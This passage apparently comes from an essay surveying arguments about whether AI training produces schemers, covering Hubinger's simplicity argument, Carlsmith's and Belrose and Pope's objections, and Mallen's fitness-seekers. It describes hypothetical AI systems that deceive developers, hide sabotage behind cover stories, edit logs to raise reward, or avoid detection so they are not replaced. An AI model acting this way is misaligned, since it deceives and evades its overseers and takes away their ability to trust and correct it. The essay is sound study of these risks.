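Hubinger argues that training will produce schemers by default. He assumes training so varied that any successful system must fully understand what its developers want. He compares three kinds of system that would all behave perfectly in such training. An *internally aligned* system has the developers' objective built into it. A *corrigibly aligned* system has a pointer to some source of instructions and aims to do whatever that source wants. A *deceptively aligned* system is a schemer.

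He illustrates them with three people who follow the Bible, an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he cares about doing what the book requires. Blaise Pascal follows it because he expects to be punished if he doesn't, so his own goals could be almost anything.

Hubinger treats each system as a world model, a planner and a goal:

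K(system) ≈ K(world model) + K(planner) + K(goal)

All three systems need much the same world model and planner, so any difference in their simplicity comes from the goal. Suppose the developers' objective takes 1,000 bits to write out, a reliable pointer to it takes 200, and "gold coins, for ever" takes 20. The pointer needs 200 bits because it has to pick out the right source in every situation, unlike a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. If the developers want something more complicated, the objective and the pointer both take more bits, while the gold coin goal still takes 20. For a complicated enough objective, the schemer, which has the gold coin goal, is the simplest of the three.

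Hubinger thinks that if schemers are ahead by ten bits, developers might close the gap with a fairly modest technique, such as combining several models. A gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. He doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

This comparison leaves out the path training takes, and Hubinger has a separate argument for when that path matters. A system might first learn to want coins in the current episode. Once it understands its training, removing the time limit from that goal gives it a reason to do what training rewards, which immediately improves its performance. Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent could find this change, because it moves in tiny steps that each have to increase reward, and a slightly longer time horizon may not be enough to motivate scheming. He compares this to a person who mostly wants to spend time with their family,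 and says no tiny change to their brain would make them devoted to the far future.

But the system's goal might never have had a time limit to remove, since Carlsmith notes that goals don't have one by default. A model that learns to solve maths problems in five minutes might still care whether they get solved afterwards. Training discourages the model from acting on this, because it would get less reward if it spent its five minutes writing to future mathematicians.

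### Small savings and extra reasoning

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but he expects the difference in simplicity to be tiny once a network has the relevant concepts. He also thinks the simplicity argument leads to implausible predictions, such as that a system trained to collect gold coins would end up maximising hydrogen.

If the concepts used most in training become the simplest ones, a goal about coins would be more likely than one about hydrogen. Carlsmith points out that this would also favour the goals developers want, because training constantly uses the concepts involved in them. A schemer behaves well to stop training from changing its goal, but good behaviour won't protect that goal if strong selection for simplicity keeps replacing goals with simpler ones anyway.

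His other objection is that a schemer has to do more thinking. It must work out that good behaviour serves its long-term aim, and keep checking whether the time has come to act. If it also sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to hide the evidence and keep its cover stories consistent. Carlsmith makes a rough comparison for a network that can do up to 10,000 steps of computation in sequence. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, it uses

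10 / 10,000 = 0.1%

of the computation available. On his estimate of the size of a concept, the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the network's parameters. He finds it hard to believe that the smaller saving would outweigh the larger cost.

The percentages make the comparison look more decisive than it is, because nobody knows how much training favours saving parameters over saving computation. If each extra bit halves a solution's probability, even a small share of the parameters could change that probability greatly. The ten steps might also be less of a burden than Carlsmith assumes. He allows that a model with some form of memory might not need to make the decision afresh each time, and that it could do some of this reasoning in parallel with other work.

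Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower, but doubts that developers can exploit this. He cites experiments in which the smallest models that could fit their training data did worst on new data, so strong pressure towards less computation would make models less useful. Milder pressure to keep average computation low might only lead the system to answer easy questions directly and scheme on hard ones, where extra reasoning is worthwhile anyway. Good behaviour on easy tests would then be weak evidence about behaviour on hard tasks.

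Carlsmith tentatively suggests that schemers have one more disadvantage. He compares two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years, one who loves stacking bricks and one who only wants the pay at the end. He would expect the enthusiast to do better, and a system with many tastes and habits suited to its task might similarly outperform a schemer. He also thinks that the benefit of a simpler goal and the burden of extra reasoning could both be too small to matter unless training optimises very hard.

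### Counting possible goals

Hubinger also presents his argument as a count of goals, in which only one is exactly what the developers want but a vast number would motivate scheming. In the general form given by *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), when a space contains many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that fit those 992 examples has about 430 million digits, and almost all of them get most other sums wrong. Yet trained networks do generalise to new sums. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which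 assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities, and dividing them into "schemer" and "not a schemer" would make the chance of a schemer 50%.

Counting functions gives the wrong answer in their example, but one can count weight settings instead. Suppose a network has room for a 1,000-bit program. If the rule for addition takes 100 bits, the other 900 can take any values, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs contain the rule. If a table of memorised answers takes 900 bits, only 2¹⁰⁰ programs contain it. This count correctly favours the rule and is equivalent to preferring short descriptions. In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes argues that the corrected count still favours schemers, because specifying one particular goal uses up bits, while a schemer's goal could be whatever the unused bits happen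 to contain.

Another commenter asked what counting the possible goals adds if simplicity already determines how likely each one is. The commenter pointed to the CoinRun agents, which learned to pursue the coin from a few counterexamples, although countless stranger goals would also have fitted those examples. Byrnes answered that the CoinRun agents were far too simple to scheme. If a system can scheme, nearly any goal fits any training data, because the best way to achieve the goal is to give the right answers for now. Counterexamples would then no longer distinguish one goal from another.

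Belrose and Pope make a similar objection to the simplicity argument. They note that a network could memorise its training examples and output a constant everywhere else, which sounds simple, but networks don't usually do this. This comparison is weaker, since such a network would need both the memorised answers and a way to recognise when to use them, so it would take longer to describe than a network with one general rule.

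The corrected count doesn't refute Hubinger's argument if it is read as a claim about description lengths, but nobody has measured those lengths for goals. Estimates of how likely scheming is therefore vary widely. Hubinger expects schemers by default, while Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Does the goal have its own slot?

Hubinger's sum also treats the goal as a separate part that training could replace without changing the planner. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks have such a "goal slot". They argue that training a whole network for a task usually works better than building it from reusable modules. A planner that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of information irrelevant to its present goal.

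They add that even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it in any broad sense. A hospital system might, for example, use a language model to propose operation plans and a classifier to pick the one that seems least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals to choose from, the system might pick a plan in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would be exploiting a flaw in the classifier, and would be unlikely to choose blackmail or hacking to prevent lawsuits.

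Language models accept a new task with each request, so something in them arguably works like a slot. But the prompt fills that slot, so this looks more like a conditional goal than a fixed aim that lasts through training. The hospital system is also much simpler than a planner that understands the world and can look for unusual ways to reach its objective.

If Belrose and Pope are right, there is less reason to expect schemers, but also less reason to predict a system's behaviour in untested situations from a general goal. They would instead predict it from patterns in the training data, and they acknowledge that this doesn't settle which patterns become more influential in unfamiliar situations.

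They also argue that spectral bias counts against scheming, because a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it is no longer being tested. This has some force, since a schemer would have to make the switch without practice. But a simple planning procedure can produce abrupt changes in behaviour, as when a chess program picks a very different move because one pawn has moved. Signs that look subtle to a person may also be easy for the network to detect.

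### Fitness-seekers

Fitness-seekers are AIs that pursue reward or something else closely connected to being selected. They have a simple general goal without being schemers. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen suggests that training might favour such a goal partly because it earns reinforcement in more situations than a narrow one.

Schemers also need to remember that they are seeking selection only for the sake of something else. If they never use that reasoning in training, it may fade away and leave a fitness-seeker. Three kinds of fitness-seeker could all do equally well in training and still treat the weekend run differently:

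| Type | What it wants | Weekend run |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | High reward in the current episode | Edits the log if the approvals count towards that reward |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | Strong reinforcement of its current action | Edits the log if that action itself earns more |
| Deployment influence-seeker | To be the system that developers put to work | Leaves the log alone if someone might notice and replace it |

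When training gives a single reward at the end of each episode, seeking reward on the episode and seeking return on the action lead to identical behaviour. The behaviour differs if developers reward actions separately. Mallen thinks return-on-the-action seekers might be less dangerous because it is nearly impossible to seize power with one action, although they could still collude across separate actions.

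To find reward-seekers, developers could run what Mallen calls an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the system full control of its own training process in an isolated environment. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects developers to withdraw it from use afterwards. An influence-seeker would decline. If developers keep training against the misbehaviour they notice, they may end up with an influence-seeker or a schemer that is harder to detect.

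A fitness-seeker's behaviour is even harder to predict after training, because there may be no reward to seek. Some fitness-seekers might always act as though they were in training, however strong the evidence against it. Others might give more weight to their other motives once they believed training was over. A reward-seeker's work could then be better than its test record suggests if it has some good values, or worse if it has a slight interest in long-term power.

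The goal may also stop making sense. "Reward" has a fairly clear meaning while developers control the scoring, but it is unclear what a reward-seeker would want if it controlled the scoring. Mallen expects that such systems may revise their goals when they reflect on them, and that even a small long-term aim could prevail.

### Assumptions beyond simplicity

A bias towards simple goals isn't enough to predict, from good behaviour in tests, that the assistant will leave the log alone. Developers also need evidence that a planner with one general goal produced that behaviour, and must know which goal it is. They could learn this from contexts where the candidate goals call for different actions, or by examining the network's internals. The goal must also have a clear meaning in the new context. "Do what the user would want" gives little guidance if two users want opposite things.

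Developers also have to know how the system's beliefs will affect its choices, especially the belief that nobody is watching. The goal must last through further training and any reflection by the system. If a forecaster were 90% sure of each of these five assumptions, and they were independent, the chance that all of them held would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. But they are probably related. For example, a schemer would try to prevent training from changing its goal.

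To make a prediction based on conditional goals, developers would instead have to know which goal the new context activates and whether that goal leads to good behaviour there. Kwon and colleagues' comparison of internal states suggests one way to measure how similarly a network represents a new prompt and its training prompts, although they tested it only on short answers.

Simplicity bias may help predict how widely a goal applies and, to a lesser extent, what the goal is. It gives almost no information about whether a particular system thinks it is being tested, or whether the next round of training will change its goal.
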